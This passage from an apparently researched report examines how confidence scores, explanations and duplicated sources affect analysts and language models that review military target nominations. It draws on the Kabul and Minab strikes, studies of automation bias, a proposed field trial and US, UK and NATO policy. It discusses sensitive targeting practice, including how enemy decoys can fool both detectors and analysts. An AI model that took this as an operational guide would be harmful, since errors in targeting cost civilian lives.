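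Telling the models to count each source only once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were fully dependent. But when reports from the same source had independent errors, the instruction made Opus and Sol discard good evidence, and their probabilities were typically off by about 21 percentage points. A blanket rule against double counting can therefore make estimates worse. But the strong results without the rule depend on the prompt including how strongly the reports depend on each other. Real prompts would seldom include this, because intelligence services rarely know it.

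A model that has to work out which sources share an origin may identify them correctly but still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on pairs of medical papers, some from the same clinical trial. When asked directly, the model identified the paper from a separate trial in all ten attempts on each of three topics. When asked to combine the evidence, it counted the paper from the same trial as independent support in all five attempts on each topic. An instruction to group papers by trial reduced this error from four attempts in five to none on two later topics. The study covered few topics, and repeated attempts on the same papers are far from independent evidence.

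Metales and colleagues tested older models with false claims about invented people. When shown one copy of a report, phi4, a small open model, accepted 21 percent of the claims. When shown three, it accepted 90 percent. Adding a note that all three were reprints of one wire story lowered this only to 82 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 percent of the claims without the note and none with it. When the copies were worded differently, it accepted 36 percent even with a similar note.

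A report's stated source can also be false. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even if nothing authenticates the claim. An enemy who can plant a document could also give it a false source.

Developers can at least check for simple double counting before they deploy a system. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two sets of reports as equivalent if they contain the same original evidence, however often other reports relay it. Fusion software should give equivalent sets the same probability, so a developer can add relayed copies of a report and see whether the probability rises.

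### People who count one source several times

People make the same mistake even when they know how the reports are related. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid people to estimate how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, made independent estimates. One group saw all four. The other group saw A's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, which had each averaged A's estimate with B's, C's or D's.

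Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the other estimate from the average of the two. People who average the four mixed reports give A's estimate 62.5 percent of the weight instead of 25 percent. In one task, the original estimates averaged 38,911, while the mixed reports averaged 25,625. The median answer was 38,886 among people who saw the originals and 32,000 among people who saw the mixed reports.

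Enke and Zimmermann scored each person from 0 (fully corrected for double counting) to 1 (no correction). The median was 0.68 with mixed reports and 0.05 with the original estimates. With mixed reports, the median hardly changed when the payment was tripled (0.65) or in a trading version where people learned the true value after every round (0.69). The main difficulty was noticing the double counting, since participants could correct for it when prompted. The median fell to 0 when they were instructed to recover the original estimates, and to 0.09 when they were given a hint to think carefully about what the intermediaries do.

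Redundant evidence can also make people more confident. In Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973), people predicted students' grades from two pairs of aptitude tests. The researchers told them that each test predicted grades equally well, but that the tests in only one pair were highly correlated with each other. People were more confident in predictions from the correlated pair, even though it predicts grades less accurately. If each test has a correlation of 0.5 with grades, for example, combining two uncorrelated tests raises the correlation to 0.71, while combining two tests that correlate at 0.8 raises it to only 0.53.

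The psychologists' explanation is that people judge a prediction by how well the evidence fits together. Correlated tests usually agree, so they seem to give a clear picture. Three reports from one phone will also agree more often than three from separate sources, so an analyst may find them more convincing.

An analyst can also double count evidence without any fusion software. Suppose the analyst reads the phone intercept, raises the odds on the house from 1:4 to 1:1, and then sees a machine score based on the same intercept. If the score seems like a second opinion, the analyst will multiply the odds by 4 again and reach 4:1, or 80 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem mathematically. In the model, a weak AI makes people's decisions worse if a moderate share of its information duplicates what they already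 know, though a strong enough AI still helps. If the overlap is high, AI assistance is never the best option for people who ignore the overlap, and either the person or the AI should decide alone. This theoretical result depends on people treating the AI's advice as fully independent. Enke and Zimmermann's participants corrected for part of the overlap, so the harm may be smaller in practice.

### The Kabul strike of August 2021

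On 29 August 2021, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul. The drone's operators believed the car was carrying Islamic State fighters and explosives, but it was a civilian car, and the strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike. His full report is classified, but a one-page summary is public and he answered reporters' questions on 3 November. Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021) quotes his finding of "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023) says that the newspaper obtained 66 redacted pages from an earlier investigation in 2023, after a lawsuit. The military never completed that investigation.

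Said had no reason to question the original intelligence. He thought the failure was probably in linking it to one house and one car: "the inference that what the intelligence is talking about is that house" (Janes). The operators then watched the car for eight hours. According to The Intercept (2021), Said suggested they had read ordinary things as signs of a threat, such as the driver picking up a laptop bag and the car being a Corolla, a common model in Afghanistan.

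The intelligence and the drone video could seem to confirm each other because they came from different sources. But an innocent driver might pick up a laptop bag about as often as an attacker would, which gives that observation a likelihood ratio near 1. It looked suspicious mainly to someone who already believed this was the right car. Small misreadings add up. As an illustration, suppose observers start with odds of 1 to 4 that the driver is an attacker. They then make ten observations that are worthless as evidence, but treat each as 1.5 times as likely if he is an attacker. They will end up 94 percent confident that he is one, the same figure as for three independent reports about the house.

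Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* notes that Said cautioned against drawing wider conclusions from a strike that took place under unusual threat and time pressure. One strike can't show how common such errors are. But haste doesn't fully explain this error, because a longer watch also gives observers more opportunities to see what they expect.

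Said recommended better sharing of the overall situation during a mission and procedures to reduce confirmation bias. These two aims can conflict. Someone who knows the intelligence can notice that the car doesn't match it, but can no longer interpret the video independently. A force could have one observer describe the video first, and only then tell them why the car is of interest and share the rest of the intelligence.

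### Showing analysts where the reports came from

A source-lineage display would show an analyst which original observations lie behind a nomination. For the house, it could read "three reports, one source: phone intercept" and give a probability of 50 percent with the intercept and 20 percent without it. The analyst could then see that the nomination depends entirely on one phone. If the three reports were independent, removing one would lower the probability only from 94 to 80 percent.

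Enke and Zimmermann's experiment is the closest test with people. Their instructions included a diagram with arrows from each computer to the intermediaries that used its estimate, and participants had to calculate some of the intermediaries' reports correctly before they could start. Most participants still double counted. Everyone had the diagram, so the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough. Most of the improvement came from the hint, which appeared on the same screen as the diagram.

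Some language models still accept false claims when shown that the supporting reports share a source. When Metales and colleagues added a table showing that three reports came from the same wire story, without instructions for using it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of false claims fell from 76 to 1 percent, but phi4's fell only from 90 to 88 percent. Together with the success of Krishna and colleagues' grouping instruction, this suggests that a display should combine reports by source instead of leaving that to the analyst. But people may respond differently from models, and neither experiment involved targets.

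A lineage display could also lead analysts to reject correct nominations. Two satellite images from the same company may have independent errors, and an analyst who treats them as one source will discard real evidence, as Opus and Sol did when told to count each source once. A useful test would therefore include both nominations based on independent reports and those based on copied reports, and measure how many correct and wrong nominations analysts accept in each case.

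In a case like Kabul, a simple lineage display might have made matters worse. It would have correctly listed the intelligence and the drone video as two sources, making their agreement look stronger. To reveal that the two were not independent, the display would also have to record whether the people interpreting the video already knew which car to suspect.

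## Whether laboratory findings carry over to targeting

The people in most experiments on scores and explanations were students, online workers or doctors, and nobody died if they accepted wrong advice. Anyone who applies the results to target review relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Scores and explanations have stable effects from one task to another.
2. Reviewing target nominations shares the features that produce those effects.
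3. Nothing in military practice cancels them.

The first premise is too strong. Heat maps made factory workers much less likely to accept wrong advice but made radiologists more likely to accept it. More of the evidence fits the narrower claim that people tend to accept more advice when it comes with a high score or with reasons, and that an explanation helps them catch errors only if they can use it to check the answer. The part about checking is still a hypothesis, because Fok and Weld developed it after many of the results were known.

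The second premise has some direct support. Analysts typically see the machine's label first and often can't verify it, as was the case for many of the participants who accepted wrong advice. Setter and colleagues' radar analysts shifted their criterion, but their sensitivity hardly changed, and sonar operators classified objects no better with heat maps. Hood's imagery analysts did better with a table of statistics, but their task was to count cars, not to reject nominations. None of these groups saw fluent written reasons, which did the most harm in the dermatology experiment.

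The third premise is the hardest to defend because target review differs from laboratory tasks in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effects.

### Rare errors

Experimenters often make the software wrong on a quarter or half of the cases so that they have enough errors to count, but a mature system may be wrong much less often. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues at Sandia varied the error rate in research meant to help nuclear inspectors, reported in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*. Online participants searched for a letter T among similar shapes, as in Gastelum's earlier study, with a simulated detector whose boxes were right on between 50 and 95 percent of the images.

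People working alone were right 79 percent of the time. They did better with the detector, even when it was right only half the time, and better still as it improved. But as the detector became more accurate, people caught a smaller share of the errors it still made. They also answered faster, which suggests they searched less carefully. A second experiment, in which all the detector's errors were of one kind, gave the same result.

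A more accurate detector can reduce the number of wrong nominations that go forward, even if the analyst misses a larger share of its errors. Suppose a detector is wrong on 20 nominations in 100 and the analyst misses a fifth of those errors, so four go forward. If an improved detector is wrong on only five, the analyst would have to miss four of those for as many to go forward.

Participants caught false boxes more often than missed targets, because they only had to look inside the box. A wrong nomination is like a false box, so the analyst has the easier of the two tasks. Gastelum and colleagues call telling a T from the other shapes "trivially easy" for anyone paying attention, so participants probably accepted false boxes because their attention lapsed. But a logging truck that looks like a launcher would be hard to reject even for an attentive analyst.

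The researchers recommend that developers accept more false boxes in order to miss fewer targets, and expect colleagues to help reject the false ones. That makes sense for inspectors, whose main fear is overlooking something, but in targeting it would send more wrong nominations to the analyst. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) uses a simulated drone task to examine how an aid's error bias affects trust and dependence. However, the task is to avoid collisions, which is fairly different from judging a label.

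Errors may not be rare in targeting. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent. Analysts reviewing output like that would have good reason to stay alert. If the software has improved since then, the Sandia result suggests that analysts now catch a smaller share of its errors. A calibrated score could partly offset this by showing them which nominations are still often wrong, but it would not help with wrong nominations scored at 0.98.

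### Time pressure and volume

Studies disagree about whether people rely more on software when they are short of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) describe the findings as mixed, since a 2008 study found more dependence on automation under time pressure and a 2022 study found less. *Offloading Score* (2026) refers to "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance, but one of the seven studies it cites is by Rosbach and colleagues.

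In one experiment, 28 trained pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Half of the images had a time limit. In about 7 percent of cases, wrong advice from the AI led a pathologist to abandon an estimate that had been right. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger and significantly increased the pathologists' reliance on the AI.

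It is unclear which of these results applies to an analyst. An analyst who can only accept or reject a nomination can't make a slightly larger error, so the frequency of reversals matters more, and that did not rise. But at most about 40 of the 560 aided estimates were reversals of this kind, too few to rule out a moderate increase. A small extra pull towards the machine's answer might also be enough to sway an analyst who is already undecided.

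Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether scores or explanations help under time pressure. Explanations that prompt checking would probably lose the most benefit, because that benefit depends on a check that may take longer than 72 seconds.

Defenders of Maven reply that most of the time it saves used to be spent gathering data rather than analysing it. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that gathering data took about 97 percent of analysts' time and analysis took 3 percent. CSIS, which quotes him, concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour.

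Cukor's figures support this argument only up to a point. If software removed all the gathering and analysts got through targets ten times as fast, they would have 10 percent of the time they used to spend on each target, which is more than three times what they used to spend on analysis. CSIS also relays an official's claim that language models make targeting another five times faster. If the two gains combine into a fiftyfold speedup, analysts would have only 2 percent of the old time per target, a third less than they used to spend on analysis. The argument therefore depends on whether commanders use the saved time for checking or for more targets.

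### Stakes and feedback

Analysts may take more care than someone earning a few cents per answer. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people deliberated longer when more depended on their decisions, but they did not reject wrong advice more often. They stood by their own correct answers less often, although that difference was not significant. In Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments, higher pay did reduce acceptance of wrong answers, but people there had a drawn route to check. Perhaps higher stakes make people work harder, but the extra work helps them reject wrong answers only when they have something to check.

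Responsibility can also make people reject good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, so they override highly reliable systems and end up less accurate than the software alone. It cites studies of baggage screening in which even expert screeners did this. In targeting, however, rejecting some correct nominations would be sensible if a wrong strike is much worse than a missed launcher.

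Analysts in war get less feedback than participants in many experiments. The people who read book reviews in Bansal and colleagues' study may have learned from the AI's obvious mistakes, but an analyst may never find out what a vehicle was. Suppose nominations marked 0.98 are wrong one time in 50, and the analyst finds out the truth about one in ten. The analyst would then hear of an error about once every 500 such nominations, which is far too rarely to learn what these errors look like.

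Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, considers the lack of feedback the main problem. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, he argues that it matters less whether a human or a machine decides than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". In this respect, target review is worse than experiments that told participants their results, but no worse than the many that didn't.

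### Deliberate deception

In most experiments the software's errors are accidental, but in war an enemy tries to cause them. Military Times quotes a Ukrainian drone developer, Matviyuk, as saying that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Besides hiding real targets, an enemy can set out decoys, which cause wrong nominations and can make well-calibrated scores inaccurate within a day. Suppose 100 nominations score 0.92, and 92 of them are launchers. If the enemy then adds one convincing decoy for each launcher, and the software nominates all 92 decoys with the same score, only 92 of the 192 nominations, or 48 percent, are real launchers.

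Two laboratory tasks come close to parts of this problem. The fake hotel reviews were written to deceive readers, and the AI was much better than people at spotting them. The dog photographs were altered to deceive the classifier, and people caught the most errors when they saw only a score. In each task, either the person or the software had an advantage over the deceiver, whereas a good decoy is meant to fool both.

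Explanations can show an enemy which features to fake. If the software cites a raised arm behind the cab as its reason for labeling an object a launcher, a decoy builder who learns this will add a raised arm. Analysts have an advantage that most study participants lacked, since they know an enemy is trying to deceive them. They can look for things that are hard to fake, such as the crew and fuel trucks that a real launcher needs, but only if they have time.

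### Several layers of review

Most laboratory participants decided alone, whereas several people review a target nomination. Suppose an analyst and a vetter would each accept 40 percent of wrong nominations. If they judge independently, 16 percent get past both, but that share rises to 40 percent if the vetter accepts whatever the analyst confirmed.

A strike on the first day of the Iran war shows how several layers can depend on one record. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, by O'Connor's count (others differ). *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation that drew on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. US databases listed the site as military. Walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017, and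 a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data on a target is old, officers are expected to verify it with NGA imagery, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that without it, reviewers had little reason to doubt the target. Some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, but Palantir told Bloomberg that identifying deficiencies in the intelligence was not its responsibility. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers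 of potential missteps.

A confidence score would probably not have helped at Minab if the software had computed it from the same database. The date of the last image check would have been more useful, because a reviewer could have acted on it.

Layers of review can also disappear. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and Erfan writes that no civilian harm official reviewed the school site. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, but reviewers who rely on it may do less checking themselves.

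### What is known from operations

Official statements about the Iran war cover how many targets US forces hit and how fast. In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions and that AI tools turn "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). He did not say how many nominations analysts had reviewed or rejected. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

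Bloomberg's investigation, as Erfan relays it, reported that work on target lists that used to take staff hours took minutes with Maven. That is slower than the 20 seconds that Israeli officers described for Lavender's junior suspects. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site, which is compatible with the retired general David Petraeus's belief that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

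Strike counts are a poor guide to how much time analysts had. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* notes that the first day's more than 1,000 targets came from a long-standing Central Command list, so many of them may not have been new machine nominations. The counts also leave out rejected nominations. The White House total averages about 340 targets a day. If 20 analysts on eight-hour shifts had reviewed only those targets, they could have spent about 28 minutes on each. If they had also rejected nine nominations for every target struck, they would have had less than three minutes for each nomination. Without the number of rejections, outsiders can't tell whether the review was thorough or hasty.

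Records of civilian deaths don't settle whether laboratory findings carry over to targeting. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises a comparison of the two years before Maven's algorithms reached Somalia in December 2017 with the two years after. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 deaths after. The minimum number of deaths per strike rose from about 0.4 to 0.5. But shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of the country an area of active hostilities, where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier, stricter standard. Because of this change, and because it is unknown which strikes used the software, the figures can't show that Maven increased harm, though they give no sign that it reduced it.

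### Expertise against tempo

Defenders of current practice argue that trained analysts with access to other sources do better than online participants. Gastelum and colleagues found some support for this. They had people search photographs for cooling towers with an aid that was right 80 percent of the time. Wrong advice made novices less accurate than they were with no aid, but it did not reduce the accuracy of a small group of nuclear experts from Sandia, who still gained from right advice. Among the pathologists, those with more experience also relied less on the AI.

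These experts could recognise a cooling tower at a glance. Gastelum and colleagues expect that experts may decide more like novices when they meet unfamiliar equipment, as an analyst facing a new decoy would. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) suggests that training offers limited protection. When an AI gave a wrong label and nothing else, trained tutors got 66 percent of the questions wrong, compared with 75.5 percent for online participants. The two groups did not differ significantly when they saw the AI's written reasoning without other aids.

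The critics' main concern is tempo. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Witnesses similarly warned Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Experimental findings on time pressure conflict, so they support this concern less firmly than the critics' tone suggests. But the defenders' best argument is that analysts can consult other sources, which takes time, so a high enough tempo would remove much of the advantage they claim.

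### A trial that could decide the matter

An armed force could test both claims by parking real vehicles, lookalikes and decoys on a training range, photographing them with its usual sensors and running its usual software on the images. The organisers would know what every nomination really showed. Working analysts would review the nominations on their normal system, with older images, radar and reports available. The organisers would vary four things at random.

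| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Display | Box and label only; with a calibrated score; with a score and written reasons; with a score and something to check, such as last week's image |
| Time per nomination | 72 seconds; ten minutes |
| Share of nominations that are wrong | 5 percent; 20 percent |
| Second reviewer | Sees the analyst's verdict and the score; sees neither |

The main results would be the acceptance rates for right and wrong nominations, reported separately. Commanders would state beforehand how much worse it is to accept a wrong nomination than to reject a right one, so that nobody could choose that weighting to suit the result. The system would also log whether analysts opened another source before they decided.

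Such a trial would need far more people than Setter and colleagues' 12. Suppose analysts accept half of the wrong nominations with one display and 40 percent with another. The organisers would need about 390 decisions on wrong nominations per display to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, provided the decisions are independent. But decisions by the same analyst tend to be alike. If each analyst judges 20 wrong nominations and the correlation between those decisions is 0.1, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, to about 1,120, which requires 56 analysts per display. With 5 percent of nominations wrong, each analyst would review 400 nominations, which takes eight hours at 72 seconds apiece and 67 hours at ten minutes apiece. The organisers might therefore have to use the higher error rate in the slower condition, which would cut the work to 17 hours. They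 would then have to compare the two speeds at that error rate.

If the defenders are right, analysts will open other sources even when they have only 72 seconds, and will accept about as few wrong nominations as they do with ten minutes. The critics' view implies that analysts will accept more wrong nominations as the time shrinks, whatever the display. Both sides could be partly right. For example, a recent image beside the nomination might keep acceptance of wrong nominations low at full speed, while written reasons raise it.

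A separate team should see the displays before it builds the decoys, so that the deception is realistic. The stakes are harder to reproduce, because analysts on a range know that nobody will be killed. The organisers could partly address this by mixing test nominations into a unit's ordinary work without identifying them, and removing them before they reach anyone who plans strikes. The results would apply only to objects, because no training range can supply people whose membership of an armed group is known for certain.

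## What military policy requires of scores and explanations

The main US and NATO policies on military AI do not require a force to run a trial like that before analysts start using its target nomination software. They generally require people to understand the software, test it and stay responsible for the results, but a force could do all of this with a display that leads analysts to accept more wrong nominations.

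### Directive 3000.09

Most of the American debate concerns Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that have some autonomy in finding, selecting or attacking targets. It requires the weapons' technologies and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree appropriate to the harm a mistaken attack could do.

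The policy requires staff to be able to explain the technology, but it doesn't require the software to explain each output to the person using it. If an engineer can describe how a detector works and which pictures it was trained on, the Pentagon could reasonably claim to comply even if the operator sees only a yellow box.

The directive also requires an interface that is "readily understandable to trained operators" and gives "transparent feedback on system status". System status might mean whether a sensor has failed or a weapon is active. The directive does not mention the probability that a label is right, so it does not require a confidence score or calibration.

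The directive's rules on testing come closer to the problem of wrong nominations. Weapons must work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries", and the list of possible causes of failure includes decoys, human error and "faulty human-machine interaction". The directive does not tell testers to show operators decoys and count how many they accept, though a tester could take the list as a reason to do so. Before certain autonomous weapons are fielded, three senior officials must also verify that people have shown they can exercise judgement through the interface. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, are exempt from that review, so the strictest check on the interface doesn't apply to them.

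It is also unclear how far the directive applies to software that only nominates targets. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators". A detector aboard an armed drone therefore falls under the directive, while the same detector in an imagery analyst's office probably does not. Maven is harder to classify because the Pentagon's dictionary counts a weapon's related equipment as part of the weapon system, and Maven's users can order a strike from the same program that shows them the detections.

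According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, so outsiders can't easily find out how it resolves such cases. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* also finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action to commanders would fall. It notes that in the Iran war, AI was already advising on steps that come before anyone aims a weapon.

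The 2023 wording may change. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update by 3 September, which was still pending in July. Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary how the new version would prevent friendly fire caused by weapons or by "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems".

### The Pentagon's AI principles

The Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in February 2020, apply to its AI in general, so they cover nomination software whether or not it counts as a weapon. The two most relevant here are "traceable" and "reliable". The traceable principle requires relevant personnel to have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it works in operation. The reliable principle requires AI to have explicit uses and be tested "within those defined uses". The target-recognition program in the 2021 Air Force test did well with one sensor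 and badly with another, so under this principle, approval for the first sensor should not extend to the second.

Neither principle mentions a score, calibration or users who face wrong outputs. Directive 3000.09 gives two Pentagon offices the job of turning the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". The Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which the directive applies to AI in weapons, called for a testing framework that includes "algorithm confidence metrics" and user feedback. That is the nearest the US guidance comes to requiring a score. But analysts won't necessarily see the metrics that testers use, and a force can collect feedback from users without finding out how many errors they accepted.

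The standing of these documents is uncertain in late 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance". The principles and the Pathway are older than the Biden memorandum, so the rescission does not clearly cover them. However, the new memorandum also requires agencies to align all their relevant policies with it. According to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), Defense Secretary Hegseth had already ordered in January that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

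### New orders and bills

NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to adopt AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not mention confidence scores or explanations, but two of its definitions could help someone evaluating them. A robust system maintains its performance even "outside intended operating conditions", which would include a new sensor angle or an unfamiliar landscape. A controllable system allows people to monitor its outcomes and correct it, and regular calibration checks are one way to monitor outcomes.

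The memorandum also ordered standardised methods for testing national security AI within 120 days (by 3 October), and a plan for an AI test range if there is money for it. Officials could use both to measure how analysts handle wrong nominations, but the memorandum leaves them to decide what the tests cover.

Opinions differ on how much NSPM-11 changed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, titled its response *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Michael Horowitz, who wrote *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* with another former official, sees more continuity than change because both administrations made commanders answerable for how their forces use AI. The text supports Horowitz insofar as it removes no explicit requirement to show scores or explanations. But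 the framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum told agencies to guard against automation bias, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent.

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed rules on 10 June in its defence authorisation bill for 2027. According to Liang, systems would have to give their controllers adequate monitoring data and "maintain records of target selection data and logic". The bill would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the Pentagon's definition of a near miss included wrong nominations that analysts caught, the repository could give analysts some of the feedback they now lack.

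NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate draft would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". Planning an attack starts well before a weapon is involved, so this could cover nomination software more clearly than Directive 3000.09 does, though the draft doesn't define the judgment it requires. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

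The House version covers many of the same issues but leaves more to the Pentagon. None of these rules was law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two bills. The full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had only been through committee. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists a narrower, enacted requirement for the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09, and to give its reasons.

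### Britain, NATO and the United Nations

The UK Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in 2022. One of them, "understanding", goes further than the American wording because it covers the software's outputs as well as the technology. It requires systems and their outputs to be "appropriately understood by relevant individuals", and it requires designers to build in ways to achieve this. Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, puts the principles into practice. According to The Cove, an Australian Army professional website, its November 2024 version calls for "appropriate human oversight".

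NATO adopted its own AI principles in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in July 2024. The "explainability and traceability" principle requires AI applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", with checks by NATO or national authorities. Another principle calls for clear human responsibility. Each member has to decide what "appropriately" means for an analyst who has 72 seconds per nomination.

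| Policy | Score or explanation? | Calibration? | Test of users on wrong outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Technology that staff can explain; no score | No | Realistic testing, but no count of errors users accept |
| US AI principles (2020) | "Appropriate understanding"; no score | No | Testing, without mention of users |
| NSPM-11 (2026) | No | No | New test methods, content left open |
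| UK ethical principles (2022) | Understanding of outputs; no score | No | No |
| NATO principles (2021) | "Understandable and transparent"; no score | No | No |

The principles are general by design, so a program manager can comply with them without calibrating the software or testing it on users, though a force that took "reliable" seriously might well do both.

The United Nations talks are unlikely to fill the gap. Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons for about a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In September 2025, 42 states called for negotiations based on the experts' draft text. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but as of July the talks had not met their main goals, partly because states disagree about how to define the weapons, Just Security reports. The draft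 covers weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Software that sends nominations to an analyst does not engage targets, so even a successful treaty might not cover it.

In 2023 the United States launched a non-binding declaration on military AI, which is the international text that comes closest to addressing the problem. It covers all military AI, including decision support. States that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve such systems well enough to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". However, a course on automation bias could make analysts aware of the problem without helping them recognise a decoy.

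### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence writing

US intelligence agencies have stricter rules for how their analysts write about uncertainty than the Pentagon has for what its software displays. Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015 and amended in 2022, separates likelihood from confidence, though people often use one word for both. Likelihood is how probable something is, while confidence is how good the basis for that judgement is, which depends on factors such as the quality of the sources and the gaps between them.

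Analysts express likelihood with standard phrases. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. They state confidence separately as low, moderate or high, and "must not combine a confidence level and a degree of likelihood" in one sentence.

An analyst might write, "The vehicle is very likely a missile launcher. We have low confidence in this judgement because it rests on one image from an unfamiliar sensor." If the judgement rested on radar and three clear photographs instead, the analyst could still write "very likely", but with high confidence. The two cases would look identical on a screen that shows only "missile launcher, 0.92".

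Despite its name, a confidence score is a statement of likelihood, and it is valid only if the software's basis for it is sound. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the new sensor's pictures are too unlike the training pictures for the detector to work properly. If so, only 25 percent of its launcher labels are right. If not, 92 percent are. The overall probability is then:

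0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.72

That lowers the judgement from "very likely" to "likely". The analyst now also knows to ask whether anyone has tested the detector on this sensor, because the answer would move the probability to either 92 or 25 percent. Displaying 0.72 instead of 0.92 would be more accurate, but the analyst couldn't tell from the number alone that the doubt was about testing. A detector that works well could also give 0.72 to a vehicle half under trees, and then the analyst should look for a better picture instead of asking for test records.

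Fusion makes the problem worse. The house with three reports from one phone could receive a fused score of 94 percent. An analyst following Directive 203 would have to describe the quality and credibility of the sources, and would almost certainly have to mention the phone. The directive also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements, so a written assessment of a suspected command post should separate the mast on the roof from the inference about what the building is for. Neither requirement applies to a label that a detector puts on a screen.

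Verbal labels can also mislead. If a display shows 0.92 as "high confidence", an analyst trained on Directive 203 may think the sources are good. A display could avoid this by showing "92 percent likely" on one line and "one image, sensor not in training data" on the next.

### The duty to verify targets

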